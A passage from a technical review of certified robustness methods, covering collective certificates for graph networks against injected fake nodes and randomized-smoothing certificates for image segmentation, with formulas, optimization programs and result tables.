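Let s = (1 − p_edge)(1 − p_node) be the probability that an edge and the node at one given end of it both survive. Then

P = (p_node + (1 − p_node)(1 − s)^τ)^ρ.

For each fake node, the noise must delete either the node itself or all τ of its edges. With p_edge = 0.9, p_node = 0.8, τ = 4 and 20 fake nodes, P is 0.73. If the noise deleted only edges, it would have to delete all 80 fake edges, which has a probability of about 0.0002.

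Since g is at most 1, a target can be certified only if P is above one half. With these settings, P stays above one half for up to 44 fake nodes. P is the same for every target, because a fake edge that survives anywhere in the graph counts against all of them. At 45 fake nodes, every target loses its certificate.

### The chance that a message gets through

Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, developed a base certificate that accounts for the target's position. Their attacker rewrites all the attributes of a few existing nodes. The method deletes edges and masks nodes at random, and the researchers calculate how often a message from an attacked node still reaches the target. They point out that the calculation requires knowing the edges of the attacked graph, since an attacker who adds edges can open any number of new routes. They also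 expected the method to work well in collective certificates, because an attacker cannot control the direct neighbours of all nodes at once.

Lai and colleagues apply the idea to fake nodes and let an optimization program choose the unknown edges. The guarantee for a single target v has four steps:

1. Let Eᵥ be the event that at least one message from a fake node reaches v in a noisy copy. Without Eᵥ, the attack has no effect on v's label in that copy. With it, the label may become anything.
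2. A message needs a path on which every edge and node survives. A path of one edge survives with probability s, and a path of two edges with probability s².
3. If a one-edge paths and b two-edge paths lead from fake nodes to v, the probability of Eᵥ is at most 1 − (1 − s)^a · (1 − s²)^b.
4. The attack can lower the share of the top label by at most this probability, and raise the share of the runner-up by at most the same amount. The prediction is safe if the bound is below half the gap, gᵥ/2.

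The formula in step 3 treats the paths as independent. Real paths often share edges or nodes and then tend to fail together, which makes it less likely that at least one survives. The formula can therefore only overestimate the danger.

For example, suppose fake node F links to the target, and fake node G links to F and to a real neighbour of the target. One path to the target has a single edge (from F), and two have two edges (from G through F, and from G through the neighbour). With the settings above, s is 0.02 and s² is 0.0004, so the bound is 1 − 0.98 · 0.9996² ≈ 0.021. Nearly all of this comes from the direct link, which counts about as much as 50 two-edge paths. If the gap is 1, the certificate fails when the bound reaches one half, which takes 35 direct links.

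### The attacker's choice of edges

The path counts depend on the edges that the attacker chooses, so the certificate has to allow for the worst choice. Taking logarithms turns the product in step 3 into a sum, in which each path adds a fixed weight. For a network with two layers, three counts matter for each target v:

- Dᵥ is the number of fake nodes linked directly to v.
- Nᵥ is the number of two-edge paths from a fake node through a real neighbour of v.
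- Fᵥ is the number of two-edge paths from one fake node through another.

The variable mᵥ is 1 if v loses its certificate and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's problem is:

maximize Σᵥ mᵥ, summed over the targets v

subject to w₁Dᵥ + w₂(Nᵥ + Fᵥ) ≥ θᵥmᵥ for every target v,

no more than τ edges at any fake node,

with every possible new edge and every mᵥ either 0 or 1.

The weights are w₁ = −ln(1 − s) and w₂ = −ln(1 − s²), and the threshold is θᵥ = −ln(1 − gᵥ/2). If the maximum is M, the collective certificate is the number of targets minus M.

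Dᵥ is linear in the attacker's choices, and so is Nᵥ, because the edges between real nodes are known. But a path counted in Fᵥ exists only if the attacker has created both of its edges, so Fᵥ is a sum of products of two choices. This makes the program quadratic, and it is NP-hard. A third layer would add products of three choices, and Lai and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

### Two linear relaxations

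The standard way to remove a product xy of two yes-or-no variables is to replace it with a new variable q and the constraints

q ≤ x, q ≤ y, x + y − q ≤ 1.

When x and y are whole numbers, these constraints force q to equal xy. The relaxation then lets all the variables take fractional values. Each target needs one product for every ordered pair of fake nodes, which adds about ρ² variables per target. With 140 fake nodes and 100 targets, that is 1.96 million variables.

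Lai and colleagues found a smaller version of the program. The number of paths that reach v through fake node j depends only on whether j links to v and on how many other fake nodes link to j, which they call zⱼ. They replace each product of zⱼ and the link from j to v with one new variable. This adds about ρ variables per target, or 14,000 in the same example. The program no longer records which fake nodes link to each other, so it allows some combinations that no real graph could have, such as only one fake node having a fake neighbour. These combinations can only help the attacker, so the bound remains valid.

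The smaller program also gives better bounds because fractional attackers gain far less from linking fake nodes to each other. Suppose the link from fake node j to a target has the value 0.01. In the standard version, each of 139 other fake nodes can send 0.01 of a path through that link, for a total of 1.39 paths. In the customized version, the total cannot exceed τ times the link's value, or 0.04 for τ = 4.

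### Results on Cora-ML and Citeseer

In the 2024 experiments, Lai and colleagues trained two-layer graph networks on Cora-ML and Citeseer with 50 training nodes per class. They capped the number of edges on each fake node at the average for real nodes, rounded up, which gave six on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer. They drew 100 targets at random from the correctly classified test nodes, so the certified ratio excludes nodes that the model already gets wrong. They averaged the results over five draws.

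Lai and colleagues estimated the label shares from 100,000 noisy copies. This may be more than the method needs, since Scholten and colleagues found no benefit beyond about 2,000 copies in a test on Cora-ML. The statistical correction that Lai and colleagues describe accounts for the number of classes but not the number of targets, so the 1% chance of error applies to each target separately. With so many copies, a stricter correction would barely change the estimates.

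The table shows certified ratios for one smoothing setting on each graph. The setting is p_edge = 0.9 and p_node = 0.8 for Citeseer, and 0.9 for both in Cora-ML.

| Graph | Certificate | 20 fake nodes | 50 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | separate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Citeseer | collective, standard relaxation | 97.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Citeseer | collective, customized relaxation | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
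| Cora-ML | separate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cora-ML | collective, customized relaxation | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 86.2% |

The separate certificates fail after 44 fake nodes on Citeseer and 118 on Cora-ML, as the formula for P predicts. The collective certificates decline slowly because each additional fake node adds only a few links. On Citeseer, 140 fake nodes have 560 links, so at 35 links per target the attacker can break roughly 16 of the 100 certificates. The program's figure is 18.8, which leaves the 81.2%, because it also counts two-edge paths, gaps below 1 and fractions of targets.

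The abstract gives the 81.2% for fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph, but 140 fake nodes are about 6.6% of Citeseer's 2,110 nodes. The 5% fits Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes. The Citeseer result is therefore slightly stronger than stated in the abstract. At 100 fake nodes, which is close to 5% of Citeseer, the certified ratio is 86.2%.

Weaker noise lowers all the figures. On Citeseer with p_edge = 0.8 and p_node = 0.7, the separate certificates are already at zero with 20 fake nodes. The customized relaxation certifies 89.4% with 20 fake nodes and 36.0% with 140, while the standard relaxation drops to zero by 100.

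With 140 fake nodes, the customized program takes about a minute to certify 100 test nodes together and less than three minutes to certify all of the more than 1,500. With 160 fake nodes and 100 test nodes, it takes less than 90 seconds, while the standard version takes roughly 1,000 seconds.

### Why the separate certificates win at small budgets

With 20 fake nodes on Citeseer, the separate certificates cover all the targets and the collective certificate covers 97%. On Cora-ML, the difference grows to ten percentage points at 100 fake nodes. The rule that a collective certificate is never below the naive count does not apply here, because the separate certificates use a different proof and the collective program is a relaxation.

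Lai and colleagues attribute the reversal at least partly to the integrality gap, and the numbers for Citeseer support this. A fake node can link to the same target only once, so 20 fake nodes give a target at most 20 direct links, short of the 35 needed when the target's gap is 1. Using the remaining edges for two-edge paths adds the equivalent of about one more link. In the whole-number program, no target with a gap above 0.7 can be lost, but the relaxed program allows a target to be partly lost. The 80 available links, at about 34 per target, then add up to 2.3 lost targets, even though no real attack with 20 fake nodes could make the classifier lose one of them.

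They also solved the original quadratic program for up to 12 fake nodes, but solving it with more took too long. As they added fake nodes, the quadratic program's certified ratio hardly changed, while the customized relaxation's fell by about 5%. They suggest that semidefinite programming might give tighter bounds because it handles quadratic constraints more precisely than linear programming does.

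Until then, the simple remedy is to compute both bounds and report the higher one. Both are valid, and they use the same noisy copies, so computing the second takes little extra work. On Cora-ML, the higher bound is 100% for up to 100 fake nodes and 88.0% at 120.

Removing the separately certified targets before solving the program, as Schuchardt and colleagues did in 2021, can raise the bound a little further. This helps only when the separate certificates cover some but not all of the targets, which is rare because P is the same for every target. In one case on Citeseer with 50 fake nodes, the separate certificates covered 99% of the targets.

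### How much of the graph the model still uses

The strongest certificates come with very heavy noise. With p_edge = 0.9 and p_node = 0.8, a node that survives keeps each of its links with probability 2%. An average node on Citeseer has three or four neighbours, and it loses all of them in about 93% of the copies in which it survives, so the smoothed model classifies papers mostly by their own words.

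A classifier that ignores citations is immune to fake nodes added after training, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper. In both papers, they discard noise settings under which the smoothed model is less accurate than such a classifier. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but a model can meet it and still make little use of the graph.

The heavy noise also makes the path bound far too cautious. The bound leaves out the case where the noise deletes the target itself, which cuts the target off from all fake nodes. With p_node = 0.9, this happens in 90% of the copies, so no attack can change more than 10% of the votes, however many nodes it adds. Any target with a gap above 0.2 is then safe. On Cora-ML, the separate certificates covered every target at 100 fake nodes, which is possible only if all the gaps were above roughly 0.8. By this argument, all of those targets would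 withstand any number of fake nodes, whereas the collective certificate guarantees only 86.2% of them at 140 fake nodes.

Smoothing lowers accuracy. In the main comparison of the 2023 paper, the smoothed model labelled 73.5% of the test nodes on Cora-ML correctly without any attack, against 81.6% for an ordinary graph convolutional network. An existing injection attack with 50 fake nodes and five edges each reduced the ordinary network to 76.4%, which is still higher than the smoothed model's accuracy without an attack, although the ordinary network has no guarantee. On Citeseer, the gap was smaller, with 67.4% for the smoothed model against 70.0%.

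### Voting over subgraphs

Newer certificates for fake nodes do not use random noise. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) splits the graph into many subgraphs, uses the same network to classify each target in every subgraph, and takes a majority vote. It treats each edge as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in one subgraph. A fake node can therefore send messages in only one subgraph and change at most one vote per target, even if it links to every node in the graph. A target whose label leads the runner-up by 41 votes is safe against 20 fake nodes.

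This removes the limit τ, and the guarantee holds with certainty. It is also much faster to compute, taking 43 seconds on PubMed, compared with almost 17 hours for the 2023 smoothing method with 50,000 noisy copies. Li and Wang also report much higher certified accuracy than that method when each fake node has at most five edges. Accuracy without an attack fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and rose by one percentage point on Citeseer.

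Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) apply the same division to training data in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*. They train a separate network on each subgraph, so a fake node in the training graph affects only one network's vote.

Both papers certify each node separately, so a collective version could only raise the number of nodes they certify. They compare their results with the 2023 certificates, which also treat each node separately, but not with the 2024 collective certificate.

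Splitting the graph can reduce accuracy, much as heavy noise does. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* shows that dividing the edges of Cora-ML among more than 50 parts leaves almost no connections within each part. Graph networks trained on such parts do about as well as a classifier that ignores edges. Using more subgraphs provides more votes and so a larger possible guarantee, but each vote is then based on less of the graph.

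## Segmenting an image under random noise

Counting separate certificates understates robustness because it lets the attacker use a different perturbation for each prediction. When the certificates rest on sampling, the count can also overstate robustness, because every estimate of a vote share has a small chance of being too high and these chances add up. This problem was mild in Lai and colleagues' main experiments on fake nodes, which certified 100 targets at a time. It can be worse in segmentation, where a network may label a million pixels.

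### Error probabilities that add up

An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has N = 1,048,576 pixels. If each pixel's test has a probability of α = 0.001 of issuing a false certificate, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as Nα, or about 1,049. The pixels' errors aren't independent, because the tests share the same noisy copies of the image, but expected values add even without independence.

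The tests reach this limit only if every pixel's true vote share is at the edge of what they should reject. Most pixels are far from that edge, but the number close to it is unknown. The general bound on the probability of at least one false certificate is the smaller of Nα and 1, which is useless here because N is so large.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which limits each test's error probability to α/N, so that the N probabilities add up to at most α. For this image, α/N is about one in a billion.

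If a label's true probability were 0.75 or less, the probability that all n votes went to it would be at most 0.75ⁿ. This bound falls below 0.001 at 25 votes and, for N = 1,000,000, below 0.001/N at 73. A test a million times stricter therefore needs only about three times as many unanimous votes.

In real images, the noisy copies often disagree about a pixel, and the correction then matters more. With 100 noisy copies, 89 votes are enough for a pixel tested alone, but the corrected test requires 98. A pixel with a true vote share of 95% then fails about 88% of the time, although its share is far above 75%. With 500 copies, the corrected test requires 431 votes, or 86%, and the same pixel almost always passes.

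### How SegCertify works

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, first consider two direct approaches that fail. One treats the entire segmentation as a single class, so changing any pixel's label produces a different class. Under noise, even a good model rarely gives the same million labels twice, so no class gets a majority. The other certifies each pixel separately and reports the smallest radius, so one unstable pixel leaves the whole image with little or no certified radius.

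Their own method, SegCertify, abstains on unstable pixels, which means that it gives them no label. It has five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of the same strength σ everywhere to a few copies of the image (ten in the image experiments). The most frequent label at each pixel becomes the guess.
2. Segment a larger batch of fresh noisy copies and count the votes for each guess. The copies must be fresh because a guess would look too good on the votes that selected it.
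3. Choose a threshold τ in advance. For each pixel, compute the probability of getting at least this many votes if the label's true share were only τ. This is the pixel's p-value.
4. Use a multiple-testing correction to decide which pixels pass.
5. Return the labels of those pixels, abstain on the rest, and report one radius for all, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.41 for τ = 0.95.

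For step 4, Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's correction to Bonferroni's. Holm's correction sorts the pixels by p-value, smallest first. The first must have a p-value of at most α/N, the second at most α/(N − 1), and so on up to α for the last. When a pixel fails its threshold, the procedure abstains on that pixel and all later ones.

The later tests are more lenient, but the probability of any error is still at most α. Suppose m pixels should fail. When the first of them is tested, at most N − m pixels have already passed, so it can pass only if its p-value is at most α/m. The probability that any of the m pixels has a p-value that small is at most m · α/m = α.

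Holm's correction never accepts fewer pixels than Bonferroni's, but it accepts more only after a large share of the image has passed. In the example with 100 copies, pixels with 97 votes pass once about 55% of the image has passed, and pixels with 96 votes pass once about 95% has.

With probability at least 1 − α, all the labels that SegCertify returns are therefore certified together at radius R. Fischer and colleagues state that the thresholded model gives these pixels the same output everywhere within this radius, which is slightly too strong. An attack of length R can lower a label's vote share from τ to about one half. The label is then still the most frequent one, so an attacker may be able to make the model abstain, but not to make it return a different label.

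### Results on street scenes

In 2021, Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes and images of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. They used a large segmentation network trained on noisy images and set α to 0.001. In some runs they shrank each image before segmenting it and then enlarged the result. The table also includes mean IoU, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

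| Model | Image scale | σ | Radius | Correct pixels | Mean IoU | Abstained | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1/2 | – | – | 96% | 0.76 | 0% | 0.4 s |
| Trained on noise, no voting | 1/2 | – | – | 89% | 0.51 | 0% | 0.4 s |
| SegCertify, 100 copies | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% | 76 s |
| SegCertify, 100 copies | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 s |
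| SegCertify, 100 copies | full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 s |
| SegCertify, 500 copies | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% | 230 s |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from training on noise. Certification lowers accuracy by only one percentage point at σ = 0.25. Shrinking the image helps because it averages out some of the noise, which explains the large difference between half and full scale at σ = 0.50.

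Mean IoU falls from 0.76 to 0.54, a much larger drop than in pixel accuracy, because it gives rare classes the same weight as roads and sky. SegCertify abstains mainly where several classes meet. Most of a distant pedestrian's pixels lie near such borders, so the pixels without a guarantee may well include the ones that matter most.

The radii are also small. The largest in the table is 0.82. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a Cityscapes image by 8/255, the limit in the attacks by Halmosi and colleagues, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 79.

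In another experiment, with 300 copies, accuracy declined slowly as τ rose to 0.92 and then collapsed, because with two million pixels, even 300 votes out of 300 can prove a share of at most 0.93. Holm's correction can't help here because its first test is as strict as Bonferroni's, and if the strongest pixel fails, so do all the others. In most settings, Holm's correction raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points over Bonferroni's, though it added 1.25 points in one that combined several image scales. Since it takes only 0.1 seconds, there's no reason not to use it.

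Sampling takes up much of the running time, and Massena and colleagues avoid it by using networks with a bounded rate of change.

SegCertify did less well on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects, where the task is to assign each of 2,048 surface points to a part of the object. Even with 1,000 copies, it abstained on 32% of the points, and accuracy fell from 81% to 62%. Noise can move a point from a chair's leg to its seat, which changes the point's correct label.

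Fischer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, which limits only the probability that more than b certificates are false. In synthetic tests with a million outputs, allowing one false certificate greatly increased the number of certified outputs. This guarantee suits a collective certificate, which counts stable outputs and can subtract the possible errors. If 900,000 pixels pass and at most 100 certificates are false, at least 899,900 pixels are stable, although the guarantee doesn't identify them.

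### A joint guarantee that is still the naive count

The correction makes the certificates valid together, but it doesn't account for the attacker having to choose one perturbation for the whole image. Every pixel that passes has the same certificate, a ball of radius R, so all labelled pixels count as robust up to R and none beyond it. In the 2022 paper, Schuchardt and colleagues accordingly describe SegCertify as the naive count applied to equal noise.

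Giving each pixel its own lower bound on q, and so its own radius, also improves the count. Pixels with nearly unanimous predictions under noise then remain certified at larger budgets. The balls are still nested, so the collective bound equals the naive count.

Schuchardt and colleagues suggest using Holm's error limits for these bounds too, but this isn't quite sound. Holm's argument requires thresholds chosen before the votes are seen, and here the votes determine the thresholds. Suppose two pixels have independent errors and true vote shares of 99% and 60%. The first bound can fail with probability about α/2 and the second with probability about α, so the chance that at least one fails can be nearly 1.5α. Bonferroni's limits, which they also describe, are safe and loosen the bounds only slightly.

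### Bounding the distance between whole outputs

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) treats the whole output as one point in a metric space instead of testing single pixels. The distance between two segmentations can be, for example, the number of pixels on which they differ. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

Let c be this centre for the clean image and c′ the centre for an attacked one. Suppose that under any permitted attack, more than half of the noisy outputs stay within a ball of radius R around c. The smallest ball around c′ contains at least half of the same outputs, and its radius is at most R. The two balls therefore share at least one output, so c and c′ are at most 2R apart.

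Finding the smallest ball can be too slow, so in practice the method uses the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others as the center. The ball centered on that output may be twice as large as necessary, which raises the bound to 3R.

Suppose the attack can have length up to σ. With the safety margins that Kumar and Goldstein use, R must then cover about 87% of the noisy outputs for the clean image. If 87% of those outputs differ from the centre in at most 20,000 of a million pixels, no permitted attack can change more than 60,000 labels, so at least 94% stay the same.

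Center smoothing gives a collective certificate without needing base certificates. A single error probability, 0.01 in the paper's experiments, covers the whole output, however many pixels it has. But the bound doesn't identify the stable pixels, and the factor of three makes it loose. If 10% of the pixels switch at random between two equally likely labels and the rest never change, two noisy outputs differ on about 5% of the image. Center smoothing triples this and allows for changes to 15% of the labels, while SegCertify abstains on 10% and can certify the other 90%.

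Kumar and Goldstein criticize SegCertify because accumulating uncertainty often leaves it with ambiguous pixels. The 95% pixel that fails with 100 copies supports this criticism, but using more copies solves that problem. Their own experiments did not include segmentation. In one, they certified a face detector's boxes. For attacks of length 2σ, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap with the original box.

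Schuchardt and colleagues later compared SegCertify with center smoothing on PASCAL VOC, using a network that segments each quarter of the image separately. SegCertify and their own method, which varies the noise between regions, both offered better combinations of accuracy and robustness than center smoothing.

### Sampling-based certificates since 2023

Several papers have built on SegCertify. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) combines certified segmentation with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by falling back on coarser classes, such as "vehicle" instead of "car". *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies SegCertify's threshold and abstention to maps that show which pixels influenced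 a classifier's decision.

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) certify the original network instead of a smoothed one. They draw random inputs from the permitted perturbations and record how far the network's class scores move. They scale each deviation by that score's usual variation, then keep only the largest one over all pixels and classes for each input. Conformal inference, a statistical method, ranks these largest deviations to set a limit that a new random input will rarely exceed. A pixel is certified if its label would still have the highest score under any deviation up to this limit.

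One number covers all the pixels, so the guarantee is joint and needs no correction. For harder cases, the researchers first approximate each output by a mixture of sampled outputs and apply the same procedure to the approximation error. They used the simpler version to compare the methods on Cityscapes, with the following shares of uncertified pixels:

| σ | τ | Radius | SegCertify | Adaptive hierarchical | Conformal inference |
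|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.07% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.08% |

The last column doesn't show greater robustness to attack. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a uniform distribution of perturbations, whereas SegCertify's holds for the worst perturbation within the radius. A random perturbation of length 0.17 is spread over six million colour values and changes a typical one by about a sixtieth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, so it would probably change few labels. The guarantee can also fail for up to 1% of the random perturbations, and an attacker can search for those. It is useful against random disturbances, but it is not a collective certificate in the sense of a bound on the worst attack.

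In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) change the shape of the noise. They find the 500 images most similar to the input and add more noise in directions in which these images vary more. On portraits, this noise alters smiles, skin tone or hair instead of producing grain. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions with the most noise.

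The segmentation test used 100 portraits from CelebAMask-HQ with τ = 0.75. At σ = 0.5, 84% of pixels were both correct and certified, compared with 27% under ordinary noise. The model abstained on 14% of pixels, compared with 40% under ordinary noise. At σ = 1, abstention under ordinary noise dropped to 9%, but only because the predictions had collapsed and were consistently wrong, with a mean IoU of 0.02.

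Niazi and colleagues point out that two kinds of noise with the same σ can differ in strength. In a face classification test at σ = 0.5, the ordinary noise had a typical length of 194 and the shaped noise 30. Certified accuracy was 45% with the ordinary noise and 91% with the shaped noise, but it reached 80% when the ordinary noise was reduced to the same length as the shaped noise. The shape therefore helps, but most of the difference came from adding less noise. Niazi and colleagues report no such comparison for segmentation.

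The paper doesn't make clear whether its segmentation guarantee holds for all pixels jointly or for each pixel separately. The pseudocode passes the noisy outputs to SegCertify, which corrects for multiple testing and so makes the guarantee joint. But the main text describes a separate test for each pixel with error α and mentions no correction, in which case the guarantee would hold only per pixel.

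In either case, the guarantee covers changes along at most 500 directions, while an attacker can alter every pixel freely. It also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed from the clean image, but a system that receives an attacked image would compute a different shape. Since all the certified pixels share the same ellipsoid, the collective bound again equals the naive count.

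## Noise that differs between regions of the input

SegCertify gives only the naive count because its certificates are nested balls. Localized randomized smoothing, which Schuchardt and colleagues proposed in a 2022 paper (presented at ICLR 2023), avoids this by adding different noise for different outputs, so that the outputs are vulnerable in different places.

This method is meant for softly local models, whose outputs depend on the whole input but mainly on a part of it. These include image models and many graph networks, which rely most on nearby nodes because linked nodes tend to be similar. For example, papers linked by a citation tend to share a subject. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, a word's label may depend mainly on a few other words, which need not be nearby.

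For an image, localized smoothing has four steps:

1. Divide the image into a grid of cells.
2. For each cell, make a separate batch of noisy copies of the whole image, with weak noise in that cell and stronger noise further away.
3. Segment the copies and keep only the labels inside that cell.
4. Take the majority vote at each pixel and join the cells into one segmentation.

The weak noise preserves the details most useful for classifying these pixels. Because the noise elsewhere is strong, an attacker must make larger changes there to affect their predictions.

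### Weights and thresholds

The base certificate follows from the one by Cohen and colleagues through a change of scale. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of the noise at input value d, which for an image is one colour value of one pixel. Dividing each input value by its own σ_d turns the noise into ordinary Gaussian noise of strength 1 everywhere. On this scale, the prediction is safe within a ball of radius Φ⁻¹(q), where q is again the label's probability under the noise. On the original scale, the ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends furthest where the noise is strongest:

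Σ_d (x′_d − x_d)² / σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))².

Schuchardt and colleagues write this condition in a more general form,

Σ_d w_d · |x′_d − x_d|^p < η.

The weight w_d sets how much a change at position d adds to the total, and the guarantee holds while that total is below the threshold η. For Gaussian noise, w_d = 1/σ_d², η = (Φ⁻¹(q))² and p = 2. The collective program accepts any base certificate of this form.

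For a single prediction, strong noise in distant regions gives little protection, because an attacker who can choose where to attack will put the whole budget where the noise is weakest. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that the guaranteed radius for a given q depends only on the smallest noise level. An attacker with many targets can't concentrate the budget this way, because the noise is weakest in a different place for each target.

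The 2022 paper also gives a version for p = 1, with noise drawn uniformly between −λ_d and λ_d and weights 1/λ_d. Its threshold of Φ⁻¹(q) is too high. Shifting one value by δ moves a share δ/(2λ_d) of the noisy copies outside the original range, so q can fall by that amount, and the correct threshold is 2q − 1, which Hong and colleagues use. The error doesn't affect the 2022 paper's experiments because none of them use uniform noise.

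### The program for many outputs

Let b_d = (x′_d − x_d)² be the squared change at position d, and let ε be the attacker's budget in ℓ2 distance. As in the graph program, tₙ is 1 if prediction n has lost its certificate and 0 if it hasn't. The MILP is:

minimize |T| − Σₙ tₙ, summed over the targets n in T

subject to Σ_d w_nd b_d ≥ ηₙtₙ for every target n,

Σ_d b_d ≤ ε²,

with every b_d at least zero and every tₙ either 0 or 1.

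The constraints stay linear, even though the budget is a distance, because the variables are squared changes. Each prediction needs only one constraint, whereas the 2021 program may need many per prediction for the points on its Pareto front.

In one example, an image has 15 cells and every pixel has q = 0.99, which gives a threshold of 5.41. The noise for each pixel has strength 0.1 in its own cell and 1 in all the others, so the weights are 100 and 1. Breaking the certificates in one cell takes a squared change of 0.054, or a distance of 0.23, so the naive count is zero for any larger budget.

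To break k cells together, the attacker needs a squared budget of at least 5.41k/(99 + k), and dividing it equally among the cells achieves this minimum. At ε = 0.5, the squared budget is 0.25. Four cells need 0.21 and five need 0.26, so the attacker can break only four, and 73% of the pixels keep their certificates. The last certificates fail at ε = 0.84.

The gain depends on the contrast between weak and strong noise. If the noise outside a pixel's own cell had strength 0.2 instead of 1, the attacker could break all 15 cells at a distance of 0.42. Stronger noise also lowers q, by an amount that depends on how local the network is. Noise of strength 1 everywhere would give a radius of 2.33 if q stayed at 0.99, but few networks can label an image reliably under that much noise.

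The linear relaxation loses some of the gain. In the example with ε = 0.5, the relaxed attacker spreads the budget over all the cells and counts 35% of each prediction as broken, which lowers the bound from 73% to 65% of the pixels. Predictions whose largest weight times ε² is below the threshold should be set aside before the relaxation is solved. All the results Schuchardt and colleagues report come from the relaxation.

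### Fewer noise patterns and fewer variables

In principle, each output could have its own noise pattern, but it would then need its own batch of noisy copies. Grouping the outputs into cells limits the number of batches to the number of cells. It also shrinks the program, because all the pixels in a cell have the same weights. Only the total squared change in each cell matters, so one budget variable per cell is enough, with no loss of precision.

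The predictions in a cell still differ in their thresholds. Schuchardt and colleagues sort the thresholds into bins and round each down to the lower edge of its bin, so all the predictions in a bin share a single variable t. Rounding down makes the certificates slightly weaker, so the final bound remains valid.

In the Cityscapes experiment, the images were shrunk to 512 by 1,024 pixels. The full linear program would have about 2.1 million variables, one for each colour value and one for each label. Using 24 cells and 2,048 bins per cell reduces this to about 49,000. Across all the experiments, solving one linear program took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds on average. Sampling, which involves running the network on noisy copies of the input, took between 70 and 1,204 seconds and so accounts for almost all of the computing time.

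### The strictly local certificate as a special case

Noise outside the receptive field of a strictly local output has no effect on q, so it can be arbitrarily strong. As it grows, the weight 1/σ_d² approaches zero, and in the limit the constraint counts only the changes inside the receptive field, just as in the program for citation graphs. For binary data, the weight can be exactly zero without taking a limit, because flipping an entry with probability one half removes all information about it.

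Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the two programs are then the same, provided both use the variance-constrained certificate explained below. Limits on single nodes carry over too, because they are linear in the budget variables. The argument also extends the strictly local certificate to images, which the 2021 paper did not cover.

At the other extreme, a grid with a single cell gives every pixel the same noise and reproduces SegCertify. With the right grid, localized smoothing can therefore always do at least as well as SegCertify.

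### Results on photographs

The main image experiment in the 2022 paper used a U-Net, a common segmentation network, and 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, reduced to 166 by 250 pixels. Schuchardt and colleagues trained a separate model for each noise setting. The baseline was a version of SegCertify that gives each pixel its own radius and counts the pixels certified at each budget.

They judged each setting by its mean IoU and its average certifiable radius. The second measure has the same name as in the graph paper but a different formula: the area under the curve of certified accuracy, the share of pixels that are both correct and certified at a given budget. Large budgets therefore get no extra weight, and wrongly labelled pixels count as zero.

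The noise increases with distance from the cell. In a grid with three rows and five columns, each additional cell of distance raises it by a fifth of the difference between two chosen levels, σ_min and σ_max. With levels of 0.15 and 1.0, the noise is 0.15 in the cell itself, 0.32 in the adjacent cells and 0.83 four columns away, and it never reaches 1.0.

A preliminary test used a strictly local network, which segmented each quarter of an image with the rest blanked out. Localized smoothing matched SegCertify's mean IoU and had an average radius up to "22.4 p.p." larger, which probably means 0.224, since percentage points are an odd unit for a distance. The content outside a quarter doesn't affect its labels, so all four quarters can use the same noisy copies, and the gain needed no extra sampling.

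The ordinary U-Net, without blanking, is the proper test of soft locality. SegCertify and localized smoothing both used 10,240 noisy copies for each pixel's vote. Localized smoothing offered better combinations of accuracy and robustness for all models with a mean IoU above 35.3%. For example, one SegCertify model with noise of 0.1 had a mean IoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24. Localized smoothing with noise levels of 0.09 and 0.2 raised the mean IoU by 6.1 percentage points and the average radius to 0.25.

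In another comparison, with noise levels of 0.15 and 1.0, counting the localized certificates one by one gave no guarantees beyond a distance of 0.45, which was worse than SegCertify with noise of 0.2. Applying the linear program to the same certificates extended the largest certifiable distance to 1.15.

The limit of 0.45 follows from the weakest noise and the number of copies. After the correction for 41,500 pixels, with a total error probability of 1%, even a unanimous vote of 10,240 copies proves only that the share is at least about 99.85%. This gives a radius of 2.97 times the noise, which is about 0.45 for the weakest noise of 0.15. The last guarantees disappear at a distance of 1.15, so very few pixels may still have a guarantee near it.

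### When the baseline gets as many noisy images

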